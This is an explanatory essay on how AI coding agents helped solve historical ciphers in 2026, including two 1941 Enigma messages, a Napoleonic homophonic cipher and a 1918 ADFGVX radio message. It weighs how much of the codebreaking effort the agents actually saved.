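# Do AI coding agents lower the effort of codebreaking that once needed experts?

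## Classical ciphers, coding agents and the parts of a codebreaker's effort

Codebreaking, or cryptanalysis, is the reading of secret messages without the key, and it has long been work for specialists. On 15 September 2026 Carter Leffer asked one of them, the retired engineer Frode Weierud, to check a solution to a German Army radio message of July 1941 that had resisted every attempt since 2005. According to Weierud's *The MVUEH Break* (2026), Leffer had only told GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, to try to break any of the unsolved messages on Weierud's website, and the model did the rest of the work. Within days prinz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher*, reported another success with the same model, and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, called Weierud's story "pretty amazing". If a general-purpose program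 can now do what specialists could not, codebreaking takes less effort than it did, but it is harder to say how much less and in which parts of the work.

A cipher turns a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext. The key is the secret setting that determines how the message is changed, and anyone who has it can recover the plaintext. Classical ciphers are those that people worked by hand or on mechanical devices before computers took over cryptography. The best known is Enigma, the machine the German military used to encrypt radio messages in the Second World War.

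### How Enigma works, and how many keys it has

Enigma looks like a typewriter with a panel of small lamps. When the operator presses a key, current runs first through a plugboard, where cables swap letters in pairs. It then passes through three wheels, each wired to replace one letter with another. A fixed reflector sends it back through the same wheels by a different path. The current passes through the plugboard again and lights the lamp for the ciphertext letter. At least one wheel turns with every keystroke, so the same letter typed twice will usually light two different lamps.

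The reflector makes enciphering and deciphering the same operation, which was convenient for operators because a receiver with the same settings could type in the ciphertext and read off the plaintext. It also means that Enigma never turns a letter into itself, since the current can never return along the wire it came in on. This second property helped codebreakers a great deal.

Because all of this is a fixed set of substitutions, a computer program called a simulator can reproduce it letter by letter. Free simulators have been available for years.

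The German Army's key sheets fixed the wheel order, ring settings and plugboard for each day. The wheel order specified which three of five wheels to insert and in what sequence. The ring setting shifted the lettered ring on each wheel against the wiring inside it. The plugboard normally had ten cables, which joined twenty letters and left six alone. For each message, the operator also chose a starting position for the wheels and sent it encrypted at the start of the message. For a July 1941 message whose header contains the letters ULR AME, the receiver set the wheels to ULR and typed AME, and the three lamps that lit gave the starting position. Anyone who recovered the day's key could therefore read all of that network's other traffic for the day.

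Ostwald and Weierud (2017), in *Modern Breaking of Enigma Ciphertexts*, set out the numbers. Choosing three wheels from five in order gives 5 × 4 × 3, or 60, wheel orders. Three wheels with 26 positions each give 26 × 26 × 26, or 17,576, starting positions. Ten cables can join twenty letters in 150,738,274,937,250 ways. The product is

60 × 17,576 × 150,738,274,937,250 ≈ 1.59 × 10²⁰,

or about 159 quintillion. This familiar figure leaves out the ring settings. Ostwald and Weierud bring them in sparingly: the left-hand ring makes no difference at all, the middle one seldom matters in a short message, and the right-hand one multiplies the count by 26. That makes 27,418,560 combinations of wheel order, starting position and right-hand ring, which they call "locations". The plugboard dwarfs them, with more than five million times as many settings as there are locations.

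The obvious attack is exhaustive search, which means testing every key in a defined set. Ostwald and Weierud calculated how long this would take on their own desktop PC, which could produce ten million trial decipherments of a 50-letter text per second. Testing every plugboard for just one of 27 million locations would take about half a year, so the whole search would take roughly thirteen million years. A computer a million times faster would still need thirteen years for one message. It would also have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, which for a very short text may be impossible in principle. The project page for the 2026 solution, *How we recovered a 1941 Enigma message*, quotes the figure of 159 quintillion and concludes that more brute force alone "was not a useful plan".

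### Cribs and the bombe

Codebreakers could break Enigma because they could guess parts of the plaintext. A crib is a word or phrase that the codebreaker expects to find there, and military writing is full of them, such as ranks, unit names, greetings and place names spelled twice for safety.

Enigma never turns a letter into itself, and this rule helps a codebreaker place a crib. One example is a German Army message of 13 July 1941, which Weierud's project labels FHPQX after its first group of letters. The ciphertext proper begins FDZCJ JDKVW PYFDW, and the plaintext has the word GRUPPE ("group") starting at the ninth letter. A codebreaker who had guessed the word but not its position could rule out the seventh and eighth letters as starting points without using a machine. If GRUPPE started at the eighth letter, its first P would fall on the P in the ciphertext, and if it started at the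 seventh, its second P would.

A well-placed crib also removes the need to search through the plugboard settings, and the British bombe used this to find the wheel positions. Polish mathematicians had been solving military Enigma since 1932. Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman developed the bombe, an electromechanical search machine, at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. It took a crib and its ciphertext and tried the wheel positions in turn. At each position it assumed one cable connection, say E to K. Where the crib has an E, the letter K must then enter the wheels. The wheels turn K into some third letter, which must be the plugboard partner of the ciphertext letter opposite. That gives a second cable, which can be followed through another pair of letters, and so on around a loop. At a wrong position the chain nearly always ends by giving one letter two partners, which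 is impossible on a plugboard, so the machine rejects the position and tries the next.

The 150 trillion plugboards thus drop out of the multiplication. What remains is 60 × 17,576, or 1,054,560 cases, which Ostwald and Weierud give as the number the bombes dealt with. Their own software version of the bombe finds all ten cables of FHPQX within seconds from the crib SIEGFRIEDSIEGFRIED. (The word is from the German spelling alphabet, where it stood for S.)

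All of this depends on having a crib. Bletchley Park usually knew where a signal came from and which service had sent it, and could sometimes guess its contents. Later codebreakers working from old documents often had no such information.

### What computers had already taken over

In *Breaking German Army Ciphers*, Sullivan and Weierud (2005) worked from photocopies of more than 500 message forms from 1941 and 1945, written in faint pencil. They did not know beforehand what any of the messages contained. Without cribs they could not use a bombe, so they used statistics.

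Their method, called hill climbing, builds on one that James Gillogly published in 1995. The program picks a location, leaves the plugboard empty, deciphers the message and scores the result by how much it resembles language. It then adds one trial cable, keeps it if the score rises, and otherwise removes it and tries another. The method works because a partly correct key gives partly correct text. Ostwald and Weierud calculate that at the right location with no cables, about 10 per cent of the letters come out right, another 19 per cent come out as a consistent substitute for the right letter, and the rest are noise. In a long message these partial matches are enough to guide the search, but in a short one chance variation easily hides them. Gillogly's single success against ten cables was with a text of 1,463 letters, but the German Army forbade messages of more than 250.

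Sullivan and Weierud closed much of that gap by changing the scoring during the climb and by taking their letter statistics from real Enigma decrypts. The decrypts mattered because Army operators wrote Q for CH and X for a full stop, which made their letter statistics different from those of ordinary German. The first break came in March 2003, and hundreds followed (ScienceBlogs, *New improvements in Enigma cryptanalysis*, 2017). On Ostwald and Weierud's later PC, FHPQX takes about ten minutes per wheel order on a single processor core, or about ten hours for all sixty. A message of only 72 letters, the only one to survive from its day, took them just under five days.

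The software spread beyond its inventors. In early 2006 Stefan Krah's M4 Project began trying to break three naval messages from 1942, enciphered on a four-wheel Enigma, by sharing the search among many home computers. *Enigma code cracked by M4 project* (Perton, 2006) reported that the project broke its first message less than two months after it started, using open-source software. According to Cipher Machines and Cryptology's *Stefan Krah's M4 Project and the Story of U-264*, a few thousand people downloaded the program. The project broke the second message on 7 March. Many good cribs come from solved messages, and Sullivan, in *Breaking M4*, then noticed that both of these contained the string MARQUANTONJOTA, part of a map reference, about a third of the way in.

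Individual volunteers also broke messages that Weierud had posted as unsolved, and Crypto Cellar Research's *Codebreaker's Honours Roll*, kept on his site, lists them. Dan Girard is credited with thirteen first breaks, all from November 2007 and from just two days' traffic, which shows how much one recovered daily key helps. Girard later broke nineteen more Enigma messages from a Swedish police collection, according to ScienceBlogs' *Unsolved ciphertexts from World War II (3)*. A separate group, founded by Michael Hörenberg in 2012, reports breaking over 70 original messages in Breaking German Navy Ciphers' *The Enigma Message Breaking Project*. A public contest of ten Enigma messages is open to people with no professional training, and the website Cipher Machines and Cryptology recorded the contest's 94th finisher in October 2025.

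Codebreakers had also used computers on hand ciphers. In ADFGVX, which German stations used in 1918, a six-by-six table replaces every letter with a pair drawn from A, D, F, G, V and X, and a keyword then rearranges the result by columns. George Lasry and three colleagues developed a computer method for breaking it, and Lasry's list of recovered keys accounts for 618 messages. About twenty messages were too badly damaged to solve this way. Klaus Schmeh posted these on his ScienceBlogs blog in February 2017, along with Lasry's keys, and readers began to solve them within a week. One reader, Norbert, wrote a small search program that inserted or deleted up to five characters at two places in the ciphertext and scored each result. By 12 March, eight of them had been solved.

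So an agent's work in 2026 should be compared with that of a skilled person at a computer who has free simulators, published algorithms and keys that other people have recovered. Bletchley Park is the wrong baseline because hobbyists with laptops had already reduced the effort enormously since then, years before language models could write a working program.

Crypto Cellar Research's *Overview of still unbroken 1941 Messages* listed fourteen on 27 July 2026, out of a collection of about 500. Twelve of them have fewer than 100 letters. One has 20, a length at which Ostwald and Weierud consider an isolated Enigma message virtually unbreakable. Three may not be Enigma messages. The fourteen remained because good software had already failed on them or had too little text to work with, and the reasons for failure often had little to do with computing power.

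### The claims of 2025

On breaking Enigma today, Gizmodo's *ChatGPT vs. Nazi Encryption* quotes Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, as saying that it would be straightforward to recreate the logic of the bombes in "a conventional program", and that the speed of modern computers would do the rest. In May 2025 several technology sites made a stronger claim, that AI could break Enigma easily. Sherrer (2025), in *WWII Enigma Code 'Would Not Remotely Be a Match For' Modern AI*, wrote that models like ChatGPT could crack it "in minutes", and TechRepublic's *Oxford Professor Says WWII's Enigma Code 'Wouldn't Stand a Chance'* (2025) said "mere minutes". Both articles drew on Wooldridge's remarks to *The Guardian*. Gizmodo also asked ChatGPT, which credited modern computing as well as AI.

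The headlines didn't mention that a software bombe breaks FHPQX in seconds only if somebody supplies the crib, SIEGFRIEDSIEGFRIED. Without a crib, the shorter messages took days of searching, if they were broken at all. The articles also left out that ordinary programs had been breaking Enigma messages for two decades, and that some messages had resisted all of those programs. TechRadar's *We watched an AI crack the Enigma code* describes an earlier demonstration with the same weakness. The system took under thirteen minutes on 2,000 cloud servers to find the settings for a made-up test sentence from 53 billion possibilities. Those possibilities are about a three-billionth of the Army machine's key count, and the reporter called the event "admittedly a marketing stunt".

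Wooldridge was right on his narrower point. Sixteen months later, a language model wrote a bombe and also found a crib to run on it.

### What a coding agent does

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools, typically a web browser, a file system and a command line for running programs. A person states a goal in ordinary words, and the model produces a next step, such as opening a page, saving code or starting a search. Ordinary software carries out that step and returns the result, which might be the text of the page, an error message or a list of the best-scoring decrypts. The model processes the result along with the record of earlier steps and produces another step. This cycle repeats until a result passes some test, the budget runs out or the person steps in.

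Conventional code does the heavy searching in this arrangement, and it runs no faster for an agent than for Girard or Norbert. The model contributes the decisions between runs. In the September case, by Weierud's account, these included picking one message from the website's list, abandoning many approaches that failed, settling on a repeated place name as the crib, and writing both a simulator and a bombe in Python and C++.

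Revising matters because a simulator with a small mistake in how its wheels step will produce gibberish even with the correct key, and the gibberish gives no clue to where the mistake is. Human programmers catch such mistakes by testing the program on a message whose key is already public, and an agent can do the same if it can run its code and see the output. Ostwald and Weierud print about a dozen such messages, with full settings, at the end of their article.

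Human input includes setting the goal, giving hints and corrections, encouraging the agent to continue, and checking its work along the way. Two runs that end with the same plaintext may have needed very different amounts of human help.

### Six parts of the effort

We can divide a codebreaker's effort into six parts: choosing a target, finding sources, knowing the method, writing software, running the search and checking the result. These require different abilities, and few people have all of them. An archivist may find a lost message form but not know how to write a hill-climbing program, and a good programmer may never learn that the form exists. Even an agent that is strong in only one part could therefore make a large difference to someone who lacks that ability.

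Choosing a target takes judgement about which messages can be broken. In 2005 Sullivan and Weierud preferred messages of around 180 letters, which were long enough for statistical methods to work and short enough to avoid trouble with the slower wheels. A beginner who picked the 20-letter message from the list of fourteen could waste months on it.

Some messages can't be broken until someone finds a better copy of the ciphertext. One message, called ALQFI and dated 28 August 1941, resisted the first attacks in 2003 and 2004. Crypto Cellar Research's *German Army Enigma Messages* records that it was broken on 14 July 2026, after a second copy turned up in the German federal archives. The two ciphertexts differed so much that no amount of computing could have produced readable text from the old one. Someone also has to transcribe the paper copy, and Sullivan and Weierud describe making educated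 guesses at nearly illegible pencil letters.

Knowing the method includes knowing the enemy's habits. Ostwald and Weierud knew the previous day's wheel order when they worked on the 72-letter message that took five days. They also knew that the Germans never put a wheel in the same slot two days running, which cut the sixty possible wheel orders to 32. The Germans also avoided repeating a wheel order within a month, which ruled out eight more orders known from other days and left 24. Each wheel order took 28 hours to test on one core, so knowing these clerical rules saved about a thousand core-hours.

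For a long time, the need to write software kept most people out of codebreaking. Weierud's group first saw some of its messages in February 2001, broke one in March 2003, and was still improving the program in 2017. Downloadable tools lower that barrier for standard problems. They help much less when a message has a missing letter or a wheel that turns over in the middle, because somebody then has to change the code. Norbert's ADFGVX program was a change of this kind. The search itself had become easy to run well before 2026, since a desktop PC and a few days were enough for most of what was breakable.

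Checking a solution is quick when the text is long and clean, but gets harder as messages get shorter. One genuine message from July 1941 has only 27 letters. Ostwald and Weierud's program finds its plaintext but then overwrites it with false solutions that score higher. They suggest that the software would need a further stage to keep the right one, by looking for words this army group often used. Leffer's solution was 82 letters long, and Weierud writes that he could tell immediately it was correct.

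## Case reports: two Enigma messages solved in September 2026

At 12:20 on 10 July 1941 a German radio operator prepared a short message for the quartermaster of the SS division Totenkopf. The quartermaster's station took it down at 17:30 and logged it as number 172. Codebreakers call it MVUEH, after its first group of letters. The encrypted text is 82 letters long, and Weierud's volunteers had been trying to read it since 2005.

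The man who used GPT-6 Astra on it is a developer at the financial data company Bloomberg, according to *开发者借助OpenAI GPT-6 Astra，破译83年前德军无线电密文* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. His surname is probably Leffen. Weierud's page about the solution spells it Leffer, and some outlets copied that, but Weierud wrote Leffen a few days later in a comment on Schneier's blog, and IT之家 also uses Leffen.

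### From an open instruction to a crib

Leffen's instruction did not specify a message, so the agent first had to find one worth attacking. *How we recovered a 1941 Enigma message*, the project's own case study, gives four reasons for choosing MVUEH. It existed in two copies, its header had survived, volunteers had recovered other keys from about the same date, and they had already solved related messages. The agent could test these different kinds of evidence against one another. MVUEH's short length was a drawback.

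The most useful of the related messages was the next entry in the quartermaster's log, number 173 (SIPVX), which Alex Shovkoplyas had solved on 9 June 2017. According to Weierud, the agent soon suspected that the two plaintexts were connected, and they turned out to be almost the same. In both, the sender asked for a route of march and an immediate reply by radio, and twice gave Rosenow as the sender's location.

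IT之家 reports that the known keys for 10 July did not fit and that automated searches produced nothing useful. The work turned to the repeated place name only after these failures. If the sender of MVUEH had also written Rosenow twice, the plaintext would contain ROSENOWROSENOW, so those fourteen letters became the crib.

A fourteen-letter crib can stand at 69 places in an 82-letter message. Enigma never turns a letter into itself, which rules out about four in ten of these places by chance. The bombe that the agent had written tested the rest and found one place where everything fitted. The search was therefore exhaustive only within the small set of cases the crib left, not across all of Enigma's keys.

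### How the solution was checked

The recovered key has wheels II, V and III, with their rings set to H, M and F. The search assumed the fourteen letters of the crib, so only the other 68 letters are evidence for the key. They decrypted to connected German, including the phrases *Angabe des Marschweges* ("details of the route of march") and *Sofort Funkantwort* ("immediate reply by radio"). SIPVX has the same wording, although the crib contained only the place name.

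The message header, GTA KCI, gave a second check. With the recovered key, typing KCI at GTA produces RWD, the position where the text begins. The left-hand ring has no effect on the body of a message, so its setting can only have come from the header, and only two of the three letters are a real test. A wrong key would pass that test about once in 676 tries. Together with 68 letters of sensible German, the match is still strong support for the key.

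In the plaintext, *bitte* ("please") appears as BTTE, and the signature, probably Waschbusch, as WASCHBBSCH. IT之家 reports Leffen's argument that these mistakes support the solution, because anyone inventing a text would probably have corrected them. The argument has some force against forgery, but the main worry with short Enigma messages is a wrong key that happens to produce something like language. The header and the 68 letters are better protection against that.

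The operator must have skipped the I in BTTE while enciphering, which is also Weierud's explanation. If the letter had been lost on the air, the receiver's wheels would have been out of step from the first word on, and the rest would be gibberish, but it is readable. The omission accounts for one of the twelve letters by which MVUEH is shorter than SIPVX. The sender of SIPVX repeated his signature, which accounts for the other eleven.

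Leffen put the code, the search data and a working 3D simulator online, so other people can repeat the calculation and the main steps of the search. IT之家 cautions that this material cannot prove the solution unique or establish what the message was historically. Weierud, who had no doubts, matters more on those points because he knew the SIPVX plaintext and the rest of that day's traffic.

### Why nobody had solved it before

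The volunteers already had the key for 10 July, but it failed on both messages. Shovkoplyas found that the sender of SIPVX had used the day's wheels and wheel order (V, I, II) but different plugboard cables and ring settings. His key failed on MVUEH too because, as the 2026 solution shows, the operator had used a different selection of wheels. Weierud does not explain why a station would send nearly the same text under two keys, neither of them the official one. The consecutive log numbers suggest that the station sent the request again after the first version proved unreadable, but that is a guess.

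The ciphertext also contained several errors that Weierud's group had made when transcribing the handwritten form. In a statistical attack, each wrong letter slightly lowers the score of the correct key. The damage can be worse for a bombe, which rejects a wheel position at the first contradiction, so one misread letter under the crib can make it reject the correct one.

The left-hand wheel moves only about once in 650 keystrokes, but in MVUEH it moved at the 72nd letter. According to the published settings, the right-hand wheel, wheel III, started at D. It advances the middle wheel each time it steps from V to W, which happened at the 19th, 45th and 71st letters and took the middle wheel from W to Z. The middle wheel, wheel V, advances the left-hand wheel when it steps on from Z, which it did at the next keystroke. Search programs often leave out the middle ring setting to save time. Such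 a program would have decrypted the last eleven letters of this message as gibberish even with every other setting right. The crib, Rosenow Rosenow, is more than twenty letters from the end, so the turnover did not affect it.

These reasons explain the failure in 2005 well, and perhaps the one in 2017. They explain less fully why the message was solved in September 2026, because better evidence had been found two months earlier. In July 2026, research in the Bundesarchiv, the German federal archives, uncovered a set of messages sent by the Totenkopf division's supply command, the Nachschubführer. Many were the senders' copies of messages that Weierud's group had known only from the quartermaster's received copies. Weierud added them to his public list with the label NF. The case study lists the second copy of MVUEH as NF 88/61, so it belongs to this collection.

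The same collection had already led to the solution of ALQFI in July, without any reported help from a language model. MVUEH had been unsolved since 2005, but for most of that time the volunteers had only the worse copy. The crib had been available since 2017, and Weierud does not say whether anyone had tried it. Someone with an ordinary software bombe, the new copy and the idea of trying Rosenow might have solved MVUEH in August, but nobody did. The agent's achievement was partly to notice that everything needed to solve it was now available.

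### Ten hours against weeks or months

IT之家, citing Leffen, reports that GPT-6 Astra worked on the problem for about ten hours at its "Extra High" setting. The case study dates the investigation to 14 and 15 September. Weierud estimates that a human researcher would have needed weeks or even months to do what the model did in those two days. If that means between two weeks and three months of full-time work, the agent was about eight to fifty times as fast, based on its ten hours of work.

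The ten hours cover all six parts of a codebreaker's effort, and no published figure shows how much time each part took. People's earlier contributions are clearer.

| Part of the effort | Already available | Added in the two-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | A public list of unbroken messages | Comparison of the candidates, choice of MVUEH |
| Finding sources | Transcriptions, an image of the second copy, the SIPVX solution | Comparison of uncertain letters, search for archive references |
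| Knowing the method | Published accounts of cribs and the bombe | Choice of crib after other approaches had failed |
| Writing software | Free simulators, published algorithms | New simulator and bombe in Python and C++ |
| Running the search | Ordinary computers | Parallel experiments, then the crib search |
| Checking the solution | The header, Weierud's knowledge of the traffic | Tests against the other 68 letters and the header |

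Weierud's estimate is best supported in the second row, because he had spent several weeks himself on the Bundesarchiv files that the agent mentioned in its logs. But in his comment on Schneier's blog, he doubted that those files had mattered to the solution. If they did not, the best-supported part of his estimate covers work that the codebreaking did not require.

The comparison also depends on the person. A member of Weierud's group already had a software bombe and knew the traffic, so they would have needed no work for the fourth row and very little for the third. Such a person could have finished quickly once they had both a correct ciphertext and the right crib, but getting both was the hard part. A programmer new to Enigma would have had to learn the machine's stepping, the Army's procedures and the logic of the bombe before writing useful code. Weeks or months is a reasonable estimate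 for that programmer, and this is the case where the agent saved the most time.

These figures don't include Leffen's own hours. He said, at least half jokingly, that he had put 99 times as much effort into the website about the problem as into breaking the cipher. Even if he exaggerated, the remark suggests that he spent little time guiding the agent.

### How independent the agent was

Weierud wrote that the model had solved MVUEH "entirely on its own", and press reports described it similarly. Tyson (2026), in *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 85-year-old 1941 Enigma-coded message in two days*, called it an "autonomous AI" in the headline. Kurfürst (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra a Claude Opus 5 rozluštily dvě zprávy ze stroje Enigma* on a Czech technology site, also described Astra as choosing and breaking the message itself.

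IT之家 describes the work differently, under a subheading that says roughly that the AI did not do it alone. It says Leffen set the goals and decided which approach to take next, while several specialised agents studied the historical material, wrote search programs, or compared results with messages already solved. The article also credits the idea of trying Rosenow to Leffen and his agents together, whereas Weierud credits it to GPT-6 Astra.

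The two accounts may both be accurate about different stages. Weierud's statement that Leffen only asked the model to try the unbroken messages describes how the work began. Leffen could still have stepped in later, when one approach after another had failed. The kind of help he gave would matter, because telling the agent to try something else takes no knowledge of codebreaking, while telling it to use the two mentions of Rosenow in the next message in the log would have given it the decisive idea.

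The case study uses "we" throughout, including for investigating the surviving copies and choosing this message. That is weak evidence for a partnership, since people write that way about work done with any tool. The case study is more specific in its acknowledgements, which credit earlier historians and cryptanalysts, and it does not claim to be the first to break Enigma or to have made a breakthrough for the whole collection.

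Full logs would settle the question, but Weierud explained on 22 September, in the comments on Schneier's blog, that only Leffen had all of them. Weierud was still analysing the logs he had when he published his account, so his description "entirely on its own" rests on partial records and on what Leffen told him. The downloadable code and search data show which programs ran, but not who proposed them. The claims that the choice of target was left open and that the model wrote the software seem well supported, but the origin of the crib remains uncertain.

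Weierud was most puzzled that the agent's logs listed two Bundesarchiv files, RS 3-3/20a and RS 3-3/63b, as containing relevant radio messages. The references are correct, but they do not appear on his website. The agent also referred to a "private collection" that he could not identify. In the comments, he wondered whether the agent had registered for a researcher's account with the archive. Begeek's *Enigma* (2026), a French report on both cases, mentions another of his theories, that another researcher had put the documents online.

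The agent may simply have copied the file number from a catalogue without opening the file. According to the log entry that Weierud quotes, the agent had inspected catalogue records, but the archive's viewer had not shown it the relevant scans, and it had not found the original image of message 172. Finding the number this way would still be competent archive work, done in hours, but it is not evidence that the agent had secret access or ciphertext the volunteers lacked.

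The agent's reliance on those volunteers is easier to document. They had deciphered the handwriting on the forms, sorted the messages by day, recovered the other keys and published the result for free. Crypto Cellar Research, Weierud's site, lists 29 messages that the group failed to break in 2003 and 2004. By 1 August 2026, the list marked 24 of them as broken. MVUEH is not on that page, but those 24 breaks show how active the field was before any agent joined it. GPT-6 Astra worked largely without human guidance during those two days, though the exact degree is still uncertain, and it could not have started without twenty years of other people's work.

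### The second message, FMNGI

Within a week of the MVUEH solution, on 20 September, someone used Claude Opus 5, a model made by Anthropic, to solve a message of 31 July 1941 called FMNGI. It has only 63 letters. Weierud announced the result two days later in his comment on Schneier's blog and wrote that the MVUEH solution had inspired it.

He did not name the person there, but Begeek names Jack Willis, whom it describes as a cryptanalyst. It reports that Willis contacted Weierud on 21 September, which fits Weierud's remark on the 22nd that he had heard the news the day before. Begeek adds that Willis steered the model much more than Leffen had, and Kurfürst also reports that Claude received more help from a human.

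The crib this time was XHARTJENSTEINX, an officer's surname with a full stop, written X, on either side. Weierud called it a very frequent signature. It also ends ALQFI, the message solved in July, whose full plaintext Crypto Cellar Research had published by 1 August. Both ALQFI and FMNGI, number 205 in the NF series, came from the supply command. Begeek writes only that the model ended up relying on the known signature. A person who had read the July solutions could have given Claude the name, told it to look for common signatures, or pointed it to the right page.

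Those possibilities imply very different amounts of expertise. If Willis supplied the crib, he did the part that took experience and Claude mainly did the programming. If he only encouraged the model to keep looking, the case is close to Leffen's. Begeek calls him a "cryptanalyst", which suggests that he supplied the crib, but news sites use the word loosely, and the article doesn't describe his training or report how many hours he spent.

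The FMNGI solution is also impressive because the message is short. Without the fourteen-letter crib, 49 letters remain to test the key, compared with 68 for MVUEH. A purely statistical search would have had little text to work with. As with MVUEH, a name from solved traffic narrowed the search.

These two cases do not show which model is better, because the models worked on different messages for different people, who gave them different amounts of help. Willis also knew from the start that the approach had just succeeded on a similar message, which Leffen could not have known.

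### What is left, and how far the two cases reach

Reports differ on how many messages are still unsolved. Actu Alt Plus' *Enigma* (2026), published on 23 September, gives twelve. Begeek, four days later, gives seven and attributes the number to Weierud, with one further message whose plaintext is known but whose key is not. The twelve may come from the July list of fourteen, minus the two new solutions. Leaving out the three messages that may not be Enigma and the one with the known plaintext would explain four of the five messages in the gap. Seven is the better figure because it comes from Weierud, who keeps the list, though only at second hand.

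The two solved messages show that this work is within reach of a general-purpose model. A developer with no reported background in codebreaking got a correct solution to a message that specialists had failed to read, and one of those specialists confirmed it. Although the second case involved more human help, it makes a lucky accident with one model a less likely explanation. The cases also show that an agent can write a working bombe when the task requires one.

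These two cases don't provide a success rate, because people whose agents failed had little reason to write to Weierud, and the total number of attempts is unknown. The messages also weren't a random sample. The agent picked MVUEH because it looked the most promising, and both messages had senders' copies from the July discovery and cribs of fourteen letters in solved traffic from the same division. The other messages on the list will be harder to solve wherever such help is missing.

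Nobody has tested the agent's contribution by giving the July documents to two groups, one with a coding agent and one with the existing software, and recording how long each took. Some of the credit for the September solutions belongs to whoever found the supply command's papers in the archive, and without such a test the agent's share is unknown.

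## Case series: other old ciphers reported solved in 2026

Leffen's post about his Enigma message led at least one other beginner, Carter Church, to try. Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer at the security company SentinelOne, gave GPT-6 Astra an enciphered letter to one of Napoleon's generals and had a reading of the whole text about six hours later. In the same week as Leffen's result, prinz announced that the model had deciphered a German radio message from 1918. By October, Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who has spent decades documenting unsolved ciphers, was saying that AI had cracked most of those on his public list.

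Both Enigma solutions relied on the same archive find and the same kind of crib, so both could have been due to the same piece of luck. The later cases involve different ciphers, archives and people.

### The letter to Marmont

Church (2026), in *Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809*, argues that a letter long listed under the year 1807 was written on an order Napoleon gave on 16 March 1809. Napoleon told his stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, to send General Marmont a letter in cipher giving the positions of all French and allied forces. Austria was preparing to attack France and its allies, and Austrian territory separated Marmont and his roughly 13,000 French troops in Dalmatia from every other French army.

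The cipher was known only from a single plate in a French army journal of 1969. It begins with one line of ordinary French, followed by 24 rows of two-digit numbers, stray letters and invented symbols. The enciphered text has 1,300 units, made up of 155 different signs. The cipher is homophonic, which means that each common letter has several signs and the clerk could pick any of them. E is by far the most common letter in French, but a clerk with ten signs for it can make each sign appear as seldom as a rare letter, so counting signs doesn't reveal which ones stand for E.

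Nobody had published a transcription, so the model first made one. It cut the plate into rows, read the signs, which were each about nineteen pixels across, and grouped the marks that appeared to be the same sign. This gave 175 provisional signs, later reduced to 155. The model then filled in the 33 letter values that Daniel Tant, a historian of French cryptology, had already compiled for this cipher. Those values accounted for 435 of the 1,300 units.

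For the rest, the model used simulated annealing, a method related to the hill climbing that Sullivan and Weierud used on Enigma. The program gives each unknown sign a letter, changes the assignment a little at a time, and scores the resulting text by how often its runs of three, four and five letters occur in French. Unlike plain hill climbing, it sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score, which helps it move on from a wrong solution that no small change would improve. The letter statistics came from the works of Hugo and Dumas and from Marmont's memoirs.

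For some signs, no letter made sense in the surrounding French. The model tried these signs as whole words, and 29 of them turned out to stand for words such as *de*, *que*, *vous* and *général*. Tant's table gave no values for any of these 29 signs. Finally, the model checked each proposed value everywhere else the sign occurs on the plate, and kept it only if it fit every time.

Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* quotes Church as saying there is "essentially zero chance" that a wrong key could give coherent text that also fits the history. He is surely right about the key as a whole. The signs missing from Tant's table occur about seven times each on average, so a wrong value for a typical sign would spoil the French in several places. Napoleon's order also survives separately, and the letter's contents match it. But the argument is weaker for rare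 signs. The value of a sign that occurs only once can be checked in only one place, and if the sign stands for a whole word, several words may fit.

Kitson (2026) reports in *'Mixed feelings' as AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* that Church spent some evenings reviewing the result and then asked Tomokiyo to verify it. Church also published his solution with a script that regenerates the reading, so anyone who knows Napoleonic French can look for mistakes.

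### How much Church had to do

Church told the news agency AFP that he needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period, according to Kitson. Live Science describes his input as one prompt and one image, which is a fair description of the run but leaves out how he got the image.

Before Church, Daniel Bourdeau had tried to solve the same letter, apparently with the help of general-purpose AI models, but stopped. According to his notes, there was "nothing to work on" because he had no access to a published copy of the ciphertext. Tomokiyo's page quotes only the opening line in French, but the 1969 journal, including the plate, is on Persée, a free French academic archive. If Church's prompt included the image, the six hours did not include finding the ciphertext, the step that had stopped Bourdeau.

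The six hours are also hard to compare with anything. Kitson writes that the task could have taken weeks without digital tools, but specialists have had such tools for a long time. Lasry's *Deciphering Historical Syllabic Ciphers* presents a program for ciphers in which signs can stand for syllables, and calls these ciphers "significantly more challenging" than regular homophonic ones. Church describes Marmont's cipher as having signs for letters, a doubled S and some common words, which makes it closer to regular homophonic ciphers. Someone with Lasry's experience could probably have solved it in days, spending most of that time transcribing the plate.

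The model may have saved the most work in transcription. Church points out that reading old signs and breaking ciphers are usually separate skills. An agent that does both can go back to the image whenever the French looks wrong and check whether it misread a sign, while two specialists would have to send the text back and forth.

### The radio message of 27 November 1918

The other case from that week is the ADFGVX message. *World War I Coded Message Appears Cracked, Finally* (Williams, 2026) gives an example of the cipher's second step, in which a keyword rearranges the letter pairs by columns. The sender writes the ten letters AGXGDDDXXF under the keyword CANDY in two rows, AGXGD and DDXXF. The sender then reads off the columns in the alphabetical order of the keyword's letters (A, C, D, N, Y) and transmits GD AD GX XX DF.

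The first pair, AG, is now split between two columns. To rejoin the pairs, the receiver must know exactly where each column starts. If one letter is lost in radio transmission, the columns after it start in the wrong place and many of the pairs no longer match. This is why damaged ADFGVX messages can be hard to decrypt even when the key is known.

prinz took the message from the damaged set that Schmeh had posted in 2017, which is on a ScienceBlogs list of fifty famous unsolved ciphers. The solution uses the key phrase TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG, "movement of troops". According to Williams, codebreakers believed that this key had come into service in December 1918, and the message would show that the Germans used it earlier.

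That could explain why the message had gone unsolved after so many attempts. The Germans changed keys about every three days, and Lasry had recovered a key for 25 to 28 November, the obvious one to try on a message dated the 27th. That key has 23 columns, while TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG has only 19 letters. A solver who trusted the date would have kept trying to correct the text using a key that could not decrypt it.

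PCW Plus' Hungarian report *Első világháborús német rádióüzenetet fejtett meg az ChatGPT* gives the decoded text: an English cruiser has arrived at Sevastopol on a date ending in 4, with the first digit missing, and an Allied squadron will follow on the 26th. The cruiser seems to be HMS Canterbury, and Williams writes that her position on those dates matches the message.

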